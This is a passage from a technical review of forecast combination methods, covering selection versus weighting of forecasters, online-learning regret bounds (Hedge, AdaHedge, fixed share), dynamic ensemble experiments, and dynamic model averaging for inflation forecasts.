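In the example with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2, mixing the two forecasts beats using the first alone after about four observations if the correlation is 0, and after about 15 if it is 0.25. At 0.45, just below the cut-off, mixing reduces the variance by only 0.3 per cent, and it takes about 320 observations for that reduction to exceed the error added by estimating the weights. So with a short record, selection can be the better choice even when the correlation is somewhat below s₁/s₂.

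Selection is also subject to estimation error, because the past record may rank the worse forecast first. That mistake is unlikely to last when the standard deviation of one forecast's errors is twice the other's. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.1, the ranking is much less certain, but neither forecast alone is a good choice when the correlation between their errors is low. With uncorrelated errors, selection gives a variance of 1 or 1.21, equal weights give 0.5525, and the optimal weights of 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.5475. The optimal weights improve on equal weights by less than 1 per cent, so it would take about 110 observations to justify estimating them.

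Dynamic weighting increases the error from estimating weights because it uses less past data. Re-estimating the optimal weights of five forecasters on a window of 20 forecasts raises the expected squared error by roughly 4/20, or 20 per cent. A window of 200 would cut that to 2 per cent. Inverse-error weights usually add less estimation error because they ignore the correlations between the forecasters' errors.

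Weights that change over time can also introduce bias. If a rule tends to give a forecast more weight when that forecast is unusually high, the combination will be too high on average, even if each forecast is unbiased.

### Why the plain average is hard to beat

In 2004, Stock and Watson used the name "forecast combination puzzle" for the finding that a plain average often beats weights designed to be optimal. Wang and colleagues trace several explanations. One is that estimating the weights reduces accuracy. Another, from Elliott (2011), is that the possible gain from optimal weights is often small. These two explanations depend on each other, because a large gain would outweigh a moderate loss of accuracy from estimation.

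*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that two combinations of the same forecasts must have surprisingly different weights before their accuracy differs meaningfully, and that variability in the underlying forecasting models can easily outweigh the effect of the weights. Suppose two forecasts have errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Equal weights give a combined error variance of 0.9. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 raise it to 0.916, an increase of less than 2 per cent. A test on a few dozen forecasts would have little chance of detecting that difference.

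Elliott and Liao (*Journal of Business & Economic Statistics*, 2026) ask how much optimal weights can gain under realistic conditions. They use forecasts of US real GDP from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, covering 1968 to 2019. Forecasters who answered in at least 40 of the same quarters had similar error variances, and every pair's errors were positively correlated, even after Elliott and Liao tried to remove shocks that nobody could have predicted. In about half of the 6,648 groups of three forecasters they formed, the plain average was more accurate out of sample than estimated optimal weights.

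They then consider forecasters with equal error variances, no negative correlations and no negative optimal weights. Among correlation patterns drawn at random under these restrictions, the plain average usually has a mean squared error less than 5 per cent above the optimum. With seven forecasters and 100 past observations, estimating the weights is expected to raise the mean squared error by 6 per cent, which exceeds the possible gain from weighting in nearly every draw. Even with 200 observations, the expected increase exceeds the possible gain in about 90 per cent of draws.

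Where the plain average does worst under the same restrictions, the optimal weights drop some forecasters entirely and weight the rest equally. The forecasters that remain have uncorrelated errors, while the dropped ones largely repeat one another.

For example, suppose three forecasters each have an error variance of 1. The first two have uncorrelated errors, and the third's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of each of the others. Averaging the first two forecasts gives an error variance of 0.5. The covariance between the third forecaster's error and the error of that average is also 0.5, so the third forecaster's optimal weight is exactly zero. Including it in a plain average raises the variance to 0.56. Ranking forecasters by individual accuracy would not identify the third as the one to drop, because all three are equally accurate.

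Elliott and Liao test a selector designed for this situation. It searches over subsets of the forecasters and keeps the subset whose plain average had the smallest past error. Keeping everyone is also an option. The table gives mean squared errors from their simulations with 100 past observations:

| Situation | Optimal weights if known | Estimated optimal weights | Plain average | Selected subset |
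|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight forecasters, only two worth keeping | 1.500 | 1.614 | 1.735 | 1.530 |
| Eight forecasters, seven worth keeping | 1.143 | 1.230 | 1.156 | 1.214 |
| Eight forecasters, random correlations | 1.385 | 1.490 | 1.407 | 1.448 |
| Seven forecasters, random correlations, optimal weights may be negative | 1.313 | 1.398 | 1.469 | 1.465 |

Selecting a subset works very well when most forecasters are redundant. When nearly all are worth keeping, searching for a subset loses more accuracy than it gains, and the plain average is better. The last row shows an exception to the puzzle. When Elliott and Liao allow correlation patterns whose optimal weights are negative, estimated weights beat the plain average even after accounting for estimation error.

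The result also depends on the forecasters being similarly accurate. If one is much better than the others, as in the example with standard deviations of 1 and 2, equal weights can be far from optimal. Elliott and Liao hold the error variances and correlations constant over time, but if the best weights change, a regression on the whole record estimates only their average.

### Matching the best forecaster or beating it

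The statistician Yuhong Yang has studied how well a combination can do when no one knows in advance which forecaster is best. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015), which Yang co-wrote, distinguishes between "combining for adaptation", where the aim is to do about as well as the best individual forecaster, and "combining for improvement", where the aim is to find a blend that does better than any of them.

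The right method depends on whether a blend can realistically beat the best single forecast. If the errors of two forecasts have standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.7, no blend with non-negative weights can beat the first forecast, so the task is to identify it. If the errors are uncorrelated, the best blend has an error variance 20 per cent lower than the first forecast's, and a method that settles on the first forecast misses that gain. Qian and colleagues argue that the forecast combination puzzle can arise simply because people use a method suited to one situation in the other.

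Their own method, multi-level AFTER, avoids choosing between the aims in advance. AFTER weights forecasters exponentially by past performance, much as a softmax does. The multi-level version treats the plain average as one more candidate forecast, so it can shift weight to the average when that is best, without estimating the equal weights, or towards a single forecaster when one is clearly better. In their simulations and real-data evaluations, this avoided the large added error from estimating weights and largely solved the puzzle.

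In an earlier paper, from 2004, Yang proved upper bounds on the mean squared error of exponentially weighted combinations. Ballarin and colleagues note that these bounds rely on assumptions about the forecasts' distributions and moments. Another branch of theory makes no such assumptions, and its guarantees hold for any sequence of outcomes.

### Guarantees for any sequence of losses

In this framework, a combining rule chooses its weights at the start of each round and then sees every forecaster's loss. The losses lie between 0 and 1. The rule's own loss is the weighted average of the forecasters' losses, which for any convex loss is at least as large as the loss of the combined forecast. Regret is the rule's total loss minus the total loss of the forecaster that proves best in hindsight:

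Rₜ = (total loss of the rule) − minₖ Lₖ(T), after T rounds,

where Lₖ(T) is forecaster k's total loss.

Here Follow-the-Leader represents selection, and Hedge, with its softmax of total losses and learning rate η, represents weighting.

de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, use a simple sequence to show how badly selection can go wrong. Two forecasters have losses of 0.5 and 0 in the first round. After that, the losses alternate between 0 and 1 for one forecaster and 1 and 0 for the other:

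| Round | First forecaster's loss | Second forecaster's loss | Leader before the round | Follow-the-Leader's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Tied | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Second | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | First | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | Second | 1 |

The leader always has the larger loss in the next round. Over 100 rounds, Follow-the-Leader loses 0.25 + 99 = 99.25. The first forecaster loses 49.5 and the second loses 50, so the regret is 99.25 − 49.5 = 49.75. The regret grows by about half a unit per round while the pattern continues.

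Hedge does better because a narrow lead barely changes its weights. For a fixed learning rate, de Rooij and colleagues prove the standard guarantee

regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

The proof compares Hedge's loss in each round with a slightly smaller quantity called the mix loss, −(1/η) ln Σₖ wₖ exp(−ηℓₖ), where ℓₖ is forecaster k's loss in that round. Over all rounds, the mix losses add up to at most the best forecaster's total loss plus (ln K)/η. The (ln K)/η term arises because the weights start equal, since the best forecaster is not known in advance. Hedge's loss exceeds the mix loss by at most η/8 per round, and summing this over all rounds gives the second term.

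A higher learning rate reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest at η = √(8 ln K/T), where the bound becomes √(T ln K/2). With two forecasters and 100 rounds, η is about 0.235 and the regret can't exceed about 5.9, whatever the losses are. The bound grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the bound per round falls from 0.059 after 100 rounds to 0.0059 after 10,000, provided η is recalculated for the longer record. The bound also grows slowly with the number of forecasters. With 1,000 forecasters and 100 rounds, it is 18.6.

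### When following the leader is better

A small change to the sequence reverses the result. De Rooij and colleagues also consider a case where the first forecaster has a loss of 1 and the second a loss of 0 in each of the first two rounds, and the losses then swap every round. The second forecaster takes the lead in the first round and never loses it. Follow-the-Leader's regret stays at 0.5, all of it from the initial tie, however long the pattern continues.

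The table compares regret after 100 rounds for these two sequences and a third in which the first forecaster always has a loss of 0 and the second always has a loss of 1:

| Rule | Leader always fails next | Lead never changes hands | One forecaster always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-the-Leader | 49.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hedge, learning rate 1 | 12.4 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Hedge, learning rate 0.235 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
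| Plain average | 0.25 | 1.0 | 50 |

Only the tuned version of Hedge stays below 5.9 in all three cases, but it isn't the best rule in any of them. The plain average does well when the forecasters have similar total losses and very badly when one of them is always right. Follow-the-Leader does well when the leader rarely changes.

De Rooij and colleagues prove that Follow-the-Leader's regret is at most the number of times the leader changes, counting the first round as a change. The leader changes in every round of the first sequence, but only in the first round of the other two. A lead can be stable but narrow, as in another of their experiments, where one forecaster pulls ahead so slowly that the totals after 1,000 rounds are 508 and 492. Follow-the-Leader and Hedge with a learning rate of 1 do very well in that experiment, while Hedge with the worst-case rate does worse.

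Alternating losses of this kind are extreme, but a similar problem can arise in practice. If one forecaster did well in growth and another in recession, and conditions switched just as the record started to favour one of them, a selector would repeatedly switch forecasters too late. The opposite sequence is closer to a stable environment in which one forecaster is better and the fluctuations in their losses are noise.

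### How long it takes to find the best forecaster

Ballarin and colleagues, in a paper revised in October 2026, study the stable case, in which each forecaster's expected loss stays the same over time and one forecaster has the lowest. The gap Δ is the difference between its expected loss and the runner-up's. Losses lie between 0 and 1, and the loss from each round is available before the next round's weights are set. This timing fits forecasts one step ahead, but longer horizons delay the feedback and need a separate analysis.

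Their sharpest bounds assume that each round's set of losses is an independent draw from the same distribution. The forecasters' losses within a round can still be related, as they usually are when everyone forecasts the same quantity. For Follow-the-Leader with at least two forecasters,

expected regret ≤ [4(1 + ln(K − 1)) + ln K]/Δ.

For Hedge with at least three forecasters and a learning rate of 2√(ln K/t) in round t,

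expected regret ≤ (5 ln K + 25)/Δ.

Neither formula contains the number of rounds. Once a rule has identified the best forecaster, it makes few further mistakes, so its expected regret stays below a constant. For ten forecasters, the constants are:

| Gap in expected loss | Follow-the-Leader | Hedge with falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 73 |
| 0.1 | 151 | 365 |
| 0.01 | 1,509 | 3,651 |

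The bounds grow without limit as the gap Δ shrinks to zero. Telling two forecasters apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² rounds, but each wrong choice adds only about Δ to the loss, so the total added loss is on the order of 1/Δ. As the gap shrinks, this total grows more slowly than the number of rounds needed to find the better forecaster.

These constants are not very informative for a short record. Regret cannot reach 151 in 100 rounds, because the loss per round is at most 1. Hedge with this falling learning rate also has a worst-case bound of √(T ln K), which for ten forecasters is only 15 after 100 rounds. With a gap of 0.1, the constant of 365 is the tighter bound only after about 58,000 rounds. Follow-the-Leader has no comparable worst-case guarantee, although its expected regret also grows no faster than the order of √(T ln K) if the losses are independent draws. Its smaller constants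 don't prove that it does better than Hedge, because both figures are upper limits, and the simulations by Ballarin and colleagues suggest that their bounds are conservative.

Forecast losses are often related over time, since a bad month tends to follow a bad month. Ballarin and colleagues extend the results to losses whose dependence fades with the time between them. For Follow-the-Leader, one version of the bound is

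expected regret ≤ 3 + 8θ(ln K + 4)/Δ²,

where θ equals 1 for independent losses and rises with the strength and duration of the dependence. This version also assumes that there are no ties for the lead after the first round. It is still constant over time, but it has Δ² in the denominator, because the proof counts changes of leader and charges up to a full unit of loss for each. With ten forecasters, a gap of 0.1 and θ = 5, the bound is about 25,000.

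Regret here is measured against the best single forecaster, so even a method with constant regret can be less accurate than a blend. With the unbiased forecasts whose errors are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 2, Follow-the-Leader and Hedge both end up with nearly all their weight on the first, for an error variance of 1. The best blend has a variance of 0.8. Adding the plain average or other fixed blends as extra forecasters, as in multi-level AFTER, extends the guarantee to them. Adding one candidate to a pool of seven raises Hedge's tuned worst-case bound by only about 3 per cent.

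### AdaHedge sets its own learning rate

The best fixed learning rate depends on how long the record will be and on how difficult the losses are, neither of which a forecaster knows in advance. AdaHedge, which de Rooij and colleagues develop, sets the rate from the losses it has seen. It keeps a running total G of the gaps between Hedge's loss and the mix loss. The next round's learning rate is

η = (ln K)/G.

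AdaHedge starts with an unlimited learning rate, so it behaves like Follow-the-Leader until the first gap appears. The larger the gap, the more AdaHedge lowers its learning rate. Gaps are large when the weight is spread across forecasters whose losses differ widely, and small when the losses are similar or one forecaster has nearly all the weight.

In the alternating sequence, AdaHedge loses 0.25 in the first round while the mix loss is zero, so G is 0.25 and the next learning rate is 0.693/0.25 = 2.77. At that rate, AdaHedge puts 80 per cent of the weight on the leader, which then fails. The learning rate drops to 1.26 and the leader's weight to 65 per cent. After the leader fails again, the learning rate drops to 0.99 and the leader's weight to 62 per cent. Follow-the-Leader would have put 100 per cent on the leader each time.

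For losses between 0 and 1, AdaHedge's regret is at most √(T ln K) + (4/3) ln K + 2. This comes to 11.2 for two forecasters and 100 rounds, compared with 5.9 for Hedge with a rate chosen for exactly 100 rounds. But AdaHedge does not need to know the number of rounds in advance. Its weights also stay the same if all the losses are multiplied by a constant, or if the same amount is added to every forecaster's loss in a round. This matters for squared errors, which have no natural upper limit and change with the units of measurement.

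AdaHedge can lower its learning rate too far. A few difficult early rounds reduce the rate, which spreads the weights. The spread weights make later gaps larger, and these reduce the rate again. In the sequence where the leader never changes, de Rooij and colleagues find that AdaHedge's regret comes close to its worst-case bound, while Follow-the-Leader has almost no regret.

FlipFlop alternates between selection and weighting. It begins with Follow-the-Leader, switches to AdaHedge's weights when the gaps from following the leader become too large compared with those from AdaHedge, and switches back when the balance reverses. Its regret is at most 5.64 times Follow-the-Leader's, plus 4.64. It also has a worst-case regret bound that grows with √T, though with larger constants than AdaHedge's. Running Hedge on top of the two rules would be simpler, but the extra layer could add regret of order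 √T even when one of the rules had almost none.

### When the best forecaster changes

All these guarantees compare a rule with a single forecaster over the whole record. That is a weak standard if the best forecaster changes. Suppose the first of two forecasters loses 0 in each of 50 rounds while the second loses 1, and then they swap for another 50 rounds. Each loses 50 in total. Hedge with a learning rate of 0.235 loses 50.5, so its regret is only 0.5. But a rule that used the first forecaster for 50 rounds and then switched to the second would have lost nothing.

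Hedge reacts slowly because the second forecaster must make up its whole deficit before it gets half the weight, which takes all 50 of the remaining rounds. The fixed-share rule prevents such a deficit from building up. After each round, it updates the weights as Hedge does, giving vₖ, and then moves a small share α towards equality:

wₖ = (1 − α)vₖ + α/K.

No forecaster's weight can fall below α/K, so a forecaster that starts doing well can regain weight quickly. With a learning rate of 1 and α = 0.01, the second forecaster still has about 0.8 per cent of the weight after 50 bad rounds, and it has 61 per cent five rounds after the swap. The rule's total loss over the 100 rounds is about 6.7, compared with 50.5 for Hedge.

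The guarantee has the same form as Hedge's, but it compares the rule with the best sequence of forecasters that switches S times. In place of ln K, it has

C = (S + 1) ln K + S ln(1/α) + (T − S − 1) ln(1/(1 − α)).

The first two terms come from not knowing which forecasters to use or when to switch. The last comes from continuing to share weight in rounds when no switch occurs. With the learning rate tuned for C, the regret is at most √(TC/2), which is 18.7 for two forecasters, 100 rounds, one switch and α = 0.01.

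A larger α speeds up recovery after a change but gives poor forecasters more weight the rest of the time. A forgetting factor also speeds up recovery. With a factor of 0.9, the first forecaster's discounted lead levels off at nearly 10 instead of growing to 50, and the second overtakes it seven rounds after the swap.

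## Regression experiments that change only the aggregation rule

Theory gives conditions under which selection or weighting should do better, but not how often real models meet them. A direct test is to train one pool of models, keep the data fixed and change only the rule that combines the predictions. Most tests of this kind use ordinary regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number from several input variables and the cases have no time order.

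### One hundred trees and three rules

Moura and colleagues ran such a test on 15 public datasets with between 186 and 9,568 cases. They used bagging to build a pool of 100 regression trees, training each tree on a different random resample of the training data. A regression tree sorts cases into groups and predicts one value for each group. They split each dataset into tenths, used each tenth once as the test set while training on the other nine, and repeated the procedure 30 times with new random splits.

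Every rule scored the trees on the ten nearest neighbours, and neighbour j's share of the score was

aⱼ = (1/distⱼ) / Σₗ (1/distₗ).

If eᵢⱼ is tree i's error on neighbour j, the tree's local squared error is Sᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼeᵢⱼ². Dynamic Weighting then gives the tree the weight

wᵢ = (1/√Sᵢ) / Σₙ (1/√Sₙ),

so a tree with four times the local squared error of another gets half its weight. The hybrid applies the same formula to the trees it keeps. It is unclear how many those were, because the printed cut-off doesn't match the rule's description in words.

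The table gives mean squared errors for six of the datasets, in units of 0.0001, with √Sᵢ as the competence score:

| Dataset | Dynamic Selection | Dynamic Weighting | Hybrid | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 4.66 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.84 |
| Concrete | 6.23 | 3.48 | 3.43 | 3.91 |
| Kinematics | 21.01 | 9.41 | 9.01 | 9.89 |
| Delta Elevators | 5.13 | 2.95 | 3.09 | 2.92 |
| Machine | 4.04 | 2.54 | 2.97 | 2.73 |
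| Triazines | 37.71 | 23.96 | 25.53 | 23.59 |

Dynamic Selection has the highest error of the four methods on all 15 datasets, between 1.6 and 2.2 times that of Dynamic Weighting. On 11 of them it also does worse than a single tree trained on all the training data. Moura and colleagues instead report that selection beats the single tree on 11 datasets, because they compare the tree with selection using whichever of eight competence measures did best on each dataset. Someone who had to choose a measure in advance could not count on that result.

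Dynamic Weighting performs much closer to the plain mean, with lower error on seven datasets, higher error on seven, and one tie. But its gains range from 4 to 12 per cent, while its losses are all below 2 per cent. The hybrid's results vary more. It beats the plain mean on six datasets, by 5 to 19 per cent, and does worse on nine, by 1 to 9 per cent. Compared with Dynamic Weighting, it has lower error on five datasets and higher error on ten.

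Random variation between the splits doesn't explain why the order changes from Airfoil to Delta Elevators. Over the 30 repetitions, the standard deviations of the three averaging methods are at most 0.08 on Airfoil and 0.02 on Delta Elevators. Local errors seem to carry useful information about the trees on some datasets and very little on others.

Bagged trees are a difficult pool for a selector. A small change in the training data can produce a very different tree, so the trees don't share much of their error, and averaging cancels much of the unshared part. If 100 trees have the same error variance and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the plain average has about half the error variance of one tree. To match that, a selector would have to find a tree with about half the usual squared error for each new case, judging from ten noisy past errors. Moura and colleagues suggest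 that this reduction in variance is why both weighting rules beat single selection. The gap could be much smaller with a few stable models that do well on different kinds of cases.

### How the competence measure changes the ranking

The neighbour-similarity measure, which compares a tree's current prediction with the neighbours' outcomes, gives a very different picture:

| Dataset | Dynamic Selection | Dynamic Weighting | Hybrid | Plain mean |
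|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematics | 6.41 | 6.79 | 6.50 | 9.89 |
| Breast Cancer | 68.36 | 70.82 | 70.26 | 72.58 |
| Bank8FM | 7.30 | 1.62 | 3.03 | 1.52 |
| Puma32H | 8.98 | 2.05 | 3.94 | 1.94 |

On Kinematics and Breast Cancer, single selection with this measure has the lowest error of any method that Moura and colleagues tried. On the other 13 datasets, Dynamic Weighting is still the best of the three dynamic rules. On Puma32H, single selection has more than four times the error of the plain mean.

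The formula explains these extremes. Let yⱼ be the outcome for neighbour j, and let ȳ = Σⱼ aⱼyⱼ be the distance-weighted average of the neighbours' outcomes. For a tree that predicts fᵢ, the score is

Σⱼ aⱼ(yⱼ − fᵢ)² = (fᵢ − ȳ)² + Σⱼ aⱼ(yⱼ − ȳ)².

The last term is the same for every tree, so the selector picks the tree whose prediction is closest to ȳ. Suppose two neighbours have outcomes of 10 and 14 and shares of 2/3 and 1/3, so that ȳ is 11.33. If three trees predict 9, 11 and 16, their scores are 9, 3.67 and 25.33, and the selector picks the tree that predicts 11.

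With 100 trees to choose from, one prediction will often be very close to ȳ. Single selection then nearly reproduces a nearest-neighbour forecast, which averages ten outcomes. The success of single selection on Kinematics is therefore weak evidence for relying on one tree. It suggests that the neighbours' outcomes predict well on that dataset, and the large errors on Puma32H and Bank8FM suggest that they predict badly on those two.

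Changing the measure can also change how evenly the weight is spread across the trees. Moura and colleagues tried both Sᵢ and its square root as the score. Both rank the trees in the same order, so Dynamic Selection gives identical results with either. Under Dynamic Weighting, dropping the square root shifts weight towards the leading trees. This lowers the error on five datasets, including Airfoil (from 2.50 to 2.31), and raises it on nine. Weighting had already beaten the plain mean on all five of the improved datasets, so concentrating the weights helps mainly where the local errors are informative.

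When trees are scored only on the closest neighbour, Dynamic Weighting has a higher error than the plain mean on all 15 datasets, by 9 to 57 per cent. The hybrid's errors are identical to Dynamic Weighting's. A likely reason is that some trees predict the closest neighbour's outcome perfectly. Inverse-error weighting gives those trees all the weight, so the hybrid drops only trees that already had none.

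Perfect local scores suggest a weakness in the experiment. Moura and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no separate validation set, so the neighbours apparently came from the training data. Each tree's resample contains about 63 per cent of the distinct training cases, so trees would often be scored on cases they had already learned. Such scores are a poorer guide to accuracy on new cases, and a rule that uses only the top-ranked tree could suffer most.

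### Other pools of models

Tsymbal, Pechenizkiy and Cunningham (2006), in *Dynamic Integration with Random Forests*, avoided this problem by scoring each tree only on cases left out of its own resample. On 27 classification datasets, they kept the same forests and changed how the trees' votes counted. At least one dynamic rule was significantly more accurate than a plain majority vote on 12 of the datasets. But selecting a single tree for each case reduced accuracy on most of those 12 and improved it on only two, both artificial problems well suited to local selection. Poor scoring data therefore can't fully explain selection's weak results with trees, although this evidence comes from votes, which behave differently from numerical averages.

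When Tsymbal and colleagues split the errors into bias and variance, they found that dynamic integration significantly reduced bias and either left variance unchanged or raised it slightly. This fits the regression results, since local weights can correct for models that are systematically wrong in some regions but help less when most of the error is random and a plain average already removes much of it.

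Rooney and colleagues compared the three rules with stacking and found them as effective as stacking when the base models were simple. The hybrid did best of the three, according to the survey in Moreira's *Travel Time Prediction for the Planning of Mass Transit Companies* (2008).

In a later experiment, the more accurate method depended on the type of model in the pool. Rooney and Patterson, in *A Fusion of Stacking with Dynamic Integration*, built pools of 25 models, each using a random subset of the input variables, and compared the hybrid with stacking on 30 datasets. With linear regressions in the pool, stacking was significantly more accurate on 11 datasets and the hybrid on 4. With model trees, which fit a linear regression within each group of cases, the hybrid was significantly more accurate on 6 and stacking on 2. Most of the remaining datasets showed no significant difference.

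Rooney and Patterson then averaged the predictions of the two combining methods, giving more weight to whichever had the lower error on held-back data. They tested this mixture with four types of model on 30 datasets, which gave 120 comparisons with each method. The mixture was significantly better than the hybrid in 36 comparisons and significantly worse in 4. It was significantly better than stacking in 24 and never significantly worse.

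A selector can also keep several models without weighting them by their errors. In *Dynamic Ensemble Selection and Instantaneous Pruning for Regression*, Dias and Windeatt (2014) trained 32 small neural networks on each of 11 datasets. They used a greedy procedure to order the networks by how well each complemented those already chosen. The static version used one order for every case, while the dynamic version used the order that worked best for the closest training case.

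The dynamic version had a lower error on seven datasets, tied on one and did worse on three. On the Servo dataset it cut the mean squared error from 0.142 to 0.066. Where it did worse, its error was at most about 7 per cent higher. The results favour choosing a subset for each case over choosing it once, but they don't show whether selection beats dynamic weighting, because Dias and Windeatt did not test weighting by local error.

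### Bus journeys in time order

Random splits put early and late cases in both the training and test sets, so even if the best model changed over time, the training data would include cases from before and after the change. These experiments can therefore test whether a rule adapts to different kinds of cases, but not whether it adapts to new conditions. *Novel Dynamic Ensemble Learning Framework Combat Dataset Shift Case Loss Given Default* (2025) studies predictions of how much lenders lose when borrowers default, using data whose characteristics change. In that study, dynamic weights significantly outperformed both individual models and static ensembles.

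Moreira kept the cases in time order, predicting bus journey times in Porto three days ahead with models retrained on a moving 30-day window. In tests on one route from January to March 2006, each rule used the same five models, whose individual errors ranged from 11.0 to 12.5 per cent on a relative scale. The plain mean had an error of 10.05 per cent. With 30 neighbours, selecting the best local model gave an error of about 11.5 per cent, and weighting all five gave about 9.7 per cent. Versions of the hybrid with different cut-offs had errors between 9.6 and 9.9 per cent.

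Weighting beat the plain mean with only one of the three ways of finding neighbours. That method used a regression tree to group journeys with similar travel times, then picked the nearest journeys in the group. With neighbours chosen by ordinary distance or by a distance that emphasised the most relevant inputs, weighting all five models was slightly worse than the plain mean at every neighbourhood size. Single selection was also sensitive to neighbourhood size. With the tree-based method, using four neighbours instead of six cut its error from 11.8 to 10.2 per cent, while the error from weighting stayed between 9.8 and 9.9 per cent.

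Moreira had chosen these five models to suit an oracle selector, a hypothetical rule that always picks the model whose forecast is closest to the outcome. On the 2004 data used to choose them, the oracle would have had an error of 5.2 per cent with the five models and 3.3 per cent with a similar pool of 25. On the 2006 journeys, real single selection had errors of 11.6 per cent with the five models and 11.4 per cent with the 25 when it used every journey in the matching tree group as a neighbour. The larger pool gave the oracle more good forecasts to choose from, but real selection could not reliably identify them from the local scores.

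Choosing the five models for the accuracy of their plain mean worked better. Single selection's error fell to 10.1 per cent, while weighting and the plain mean each had an error of 9.9 per cent. With 25 models chosen this way, selection had an error of 9.7 per cent and weighting 9.6 per cent. So the large gap between selection and weighting in the first pool came partly from the models in it.

Moreira also extended the test of the original five models to August 2006. The model with the lowest error from January to March, 11.0 per cent, had the highest over the full eight months, 16.7 per cent. The plain mean's error rose to 11.1 per cent and that of Dynamic Weighting to 10.8 per cent. Single selection, which chooses a model afresh for each journey, had an error of 12.4 per cent, higher than the 11.7 per cent from using the best of the five models throughout. It avoided much of the added error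 from the model that deteriorated, but combining models avoided more of it.

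## Economic and financial forecasts

A quarterly economic series provides only four forecast errors a year, so the economy may have changed by the time there are enough errors to rank the models. The variables that predicted inflation in the 1970s may not predict it now, and some may help only in recessions. Economists have tested weighting and selection on this problem with two closely related methods, dynamic model averaging and dynamic model selection.

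### One recursion, two last steps

Raftery, Kárný and Ettler introduced dynamic model averaging in 2010 and applied it to a cold rolling mill, which presses metal into thin sheets. Koop and Korobilis applied it to US inflation in *Forecasting Inflation Using Dynamic Model Averaging* (2012).

The method updates the models' weights in two steps. Let πₖ(t) be model k's weight before the outcome at time t, and let pₖ(t) be the probability density that the model gave to that outcome. The first step is Bayes' rule:

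uₖ(t) = πₖ(t) pₖ(t) / Σⱼ πⱼ(t) pⱼ(t).

The second step prepares the weights for the next forecast, using a forgetting factor λ:

πₖ(t + 1) = [uₖ(t)^λ + c] / Σⱼ [uⱼ(t)^λ + c].

Here c is the tiny constant that keeps every weight above zero. With λ = 1 and c = 0, the method is ordinary Bayesian model averaging.

Dynamic model averaging mixes all the models' forecasts using the weights πₖ(t + 1), while dynamic model selection uses only the model with the largest weight.

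Suppose two models start with equal weights and assign densities of 0.4 and 0.1 to the first outcome. Bayes' rule changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, and a forgetting factor of 0.9 then moves them back to 0.78 and 0.22. If the models assign densities of 0.1 and 0.4 to the next outcome, the weights become 0.47 and 0.53. Averaging has shifted 31 percentage points of weight from the first model to the second, while selection has switched entirely to the second, even though each model has made one good forecast and one bad one.

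Koop and Korobilis note that both methods have strong statistical foundations, but that policymakers may dislike a forecasting model that keeps changing and prefer gradual reweighting.

### Inflation forecasts from thousands of regressions

The models in Koop and Korobilis's study are regressions that predict inflation from its own past values and some subset of 14 other variables. These include unemployment, housing starts, the money supply and a survey of inflation expectations. Including or leaving out each variable gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible models.

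A full statistical treatment would need about 268 million numbers to specify the probability of switching from each model to every other. The forgetting factor replaces these with a single number. A second forgetting factor lets each regression's coefficients drift. Each quarter, the method divides the variance of each coefficient estimate by this factor rather than estimating how fast the coefficients drift. This makes the estimates less certain and more responsive to new data. Data from five years ago count about 80 per cent as much as last quarter's at a factor of 0.99, and about 35 per cent as much at 0.95.

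Koop and Korobilis tested the methods on quarterly data from 1960 to 2008, using two measures of inflation. The set of useful predictors changed substantially over time. Averaging and selection both forecast very well, and in most cases considerably better than the alternatives, whether judged by squared error, absolute error or the probability density assigned to the actual outcome. The alternatives included regressions with fixed predictors whose coefficients could drift. These results support letting the model change over time, but they don't show whether averaging or selection is better, since both allow such changes.

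Later studies qualify the result. Bernaciak and Griffin report that Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide found dynamic model averaging about as accurate as their own, more complex pooling method for forecasting inflation and output growth. Beckmann and Schüssler (2014) predicted financial returns with a Bayesian version of dynamic model averaging and found that models with economic variables helped only in very limited periods.

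Yusupova, Pavlidis and Pavlidis noticed in 2019, according to Bernaciak and Griffin, that Koop and Korobilis had kept the constant c but that later studies and software dropped it. They found that c often critically affects how the weights change, so two studies that both report "dynamic model averaging" may have used rules that behave quite differently.

### Sudden changes of level

Bernaciak and Griffin simulated a series whose level jumps between −1, 0 and 1 over about 2,000 periods. Some levels last for hundreds of periods and others for only ten. Each of 20 forecasters assumes a fixed level, spaced evenly from −2 to 2, but otherwise uses the correct model of the series, apart from a little noise. Because no forecaster is right all the time, a good rule must identify those whose assumed levels are near the current one and switch quickly when it changes.

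The measure of accuracy is the mean log score, which is the average logarithm of the density a forecast gave to the outcome. Higher is better, and an advantage of 0.1 means that the typical outcome received about 10 per cent more density. The figures are averages over ten runs:

| Rule | Mean log score |
|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | −4.34 |
| Best forecaster of the last five periods | −0.71 |
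| Dynamic model averaging, forgetting factor 0.95 | −0.70 |
| Plain average of the best three of the last five periods | −0.52 |
| Dynamic model averaging, factor chosen on the first 250 periods | −0.50 |
| Two-layer averaging, factor chosen on the first 250 periods | −0.42 |

Bayesian model averaging did so badly because it quickly settled on one forecaster, which was wrong whenever the level changed. Dynamic model averaging did much better, but its score depended heavily on the forgetting factor. Two-layer averaging, which averages over forgetting factors as well as forecasters, scored between −0.43 and −0.42 for every final-layer forgetting factor from 0.6 to 0.95. When the second layer selected one forgetting factor instead of averaging over them, the best score was −0.46.

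The tiny constant also seems to have mattered. With a forgetting factor of 1, dynamic model averaging differs from Bayesian model averaging only by this constant, here 10⁻²⁰, yet it scored −0.80 while Bayesian model averaging scored −4.34. A forecaster whose level is wrong by 1 falls behind an accurate one by more than 5 units of log score per period. Without the constant, a forecaster that has been wrong for 300 periods needs about 300 accurate periods to catch up. The constant limits the deficit to about 46 units, which a forecaster can make up in fewer than ten periods. It works much like the small share of weight that the fixed-share rule gives every forecaster.

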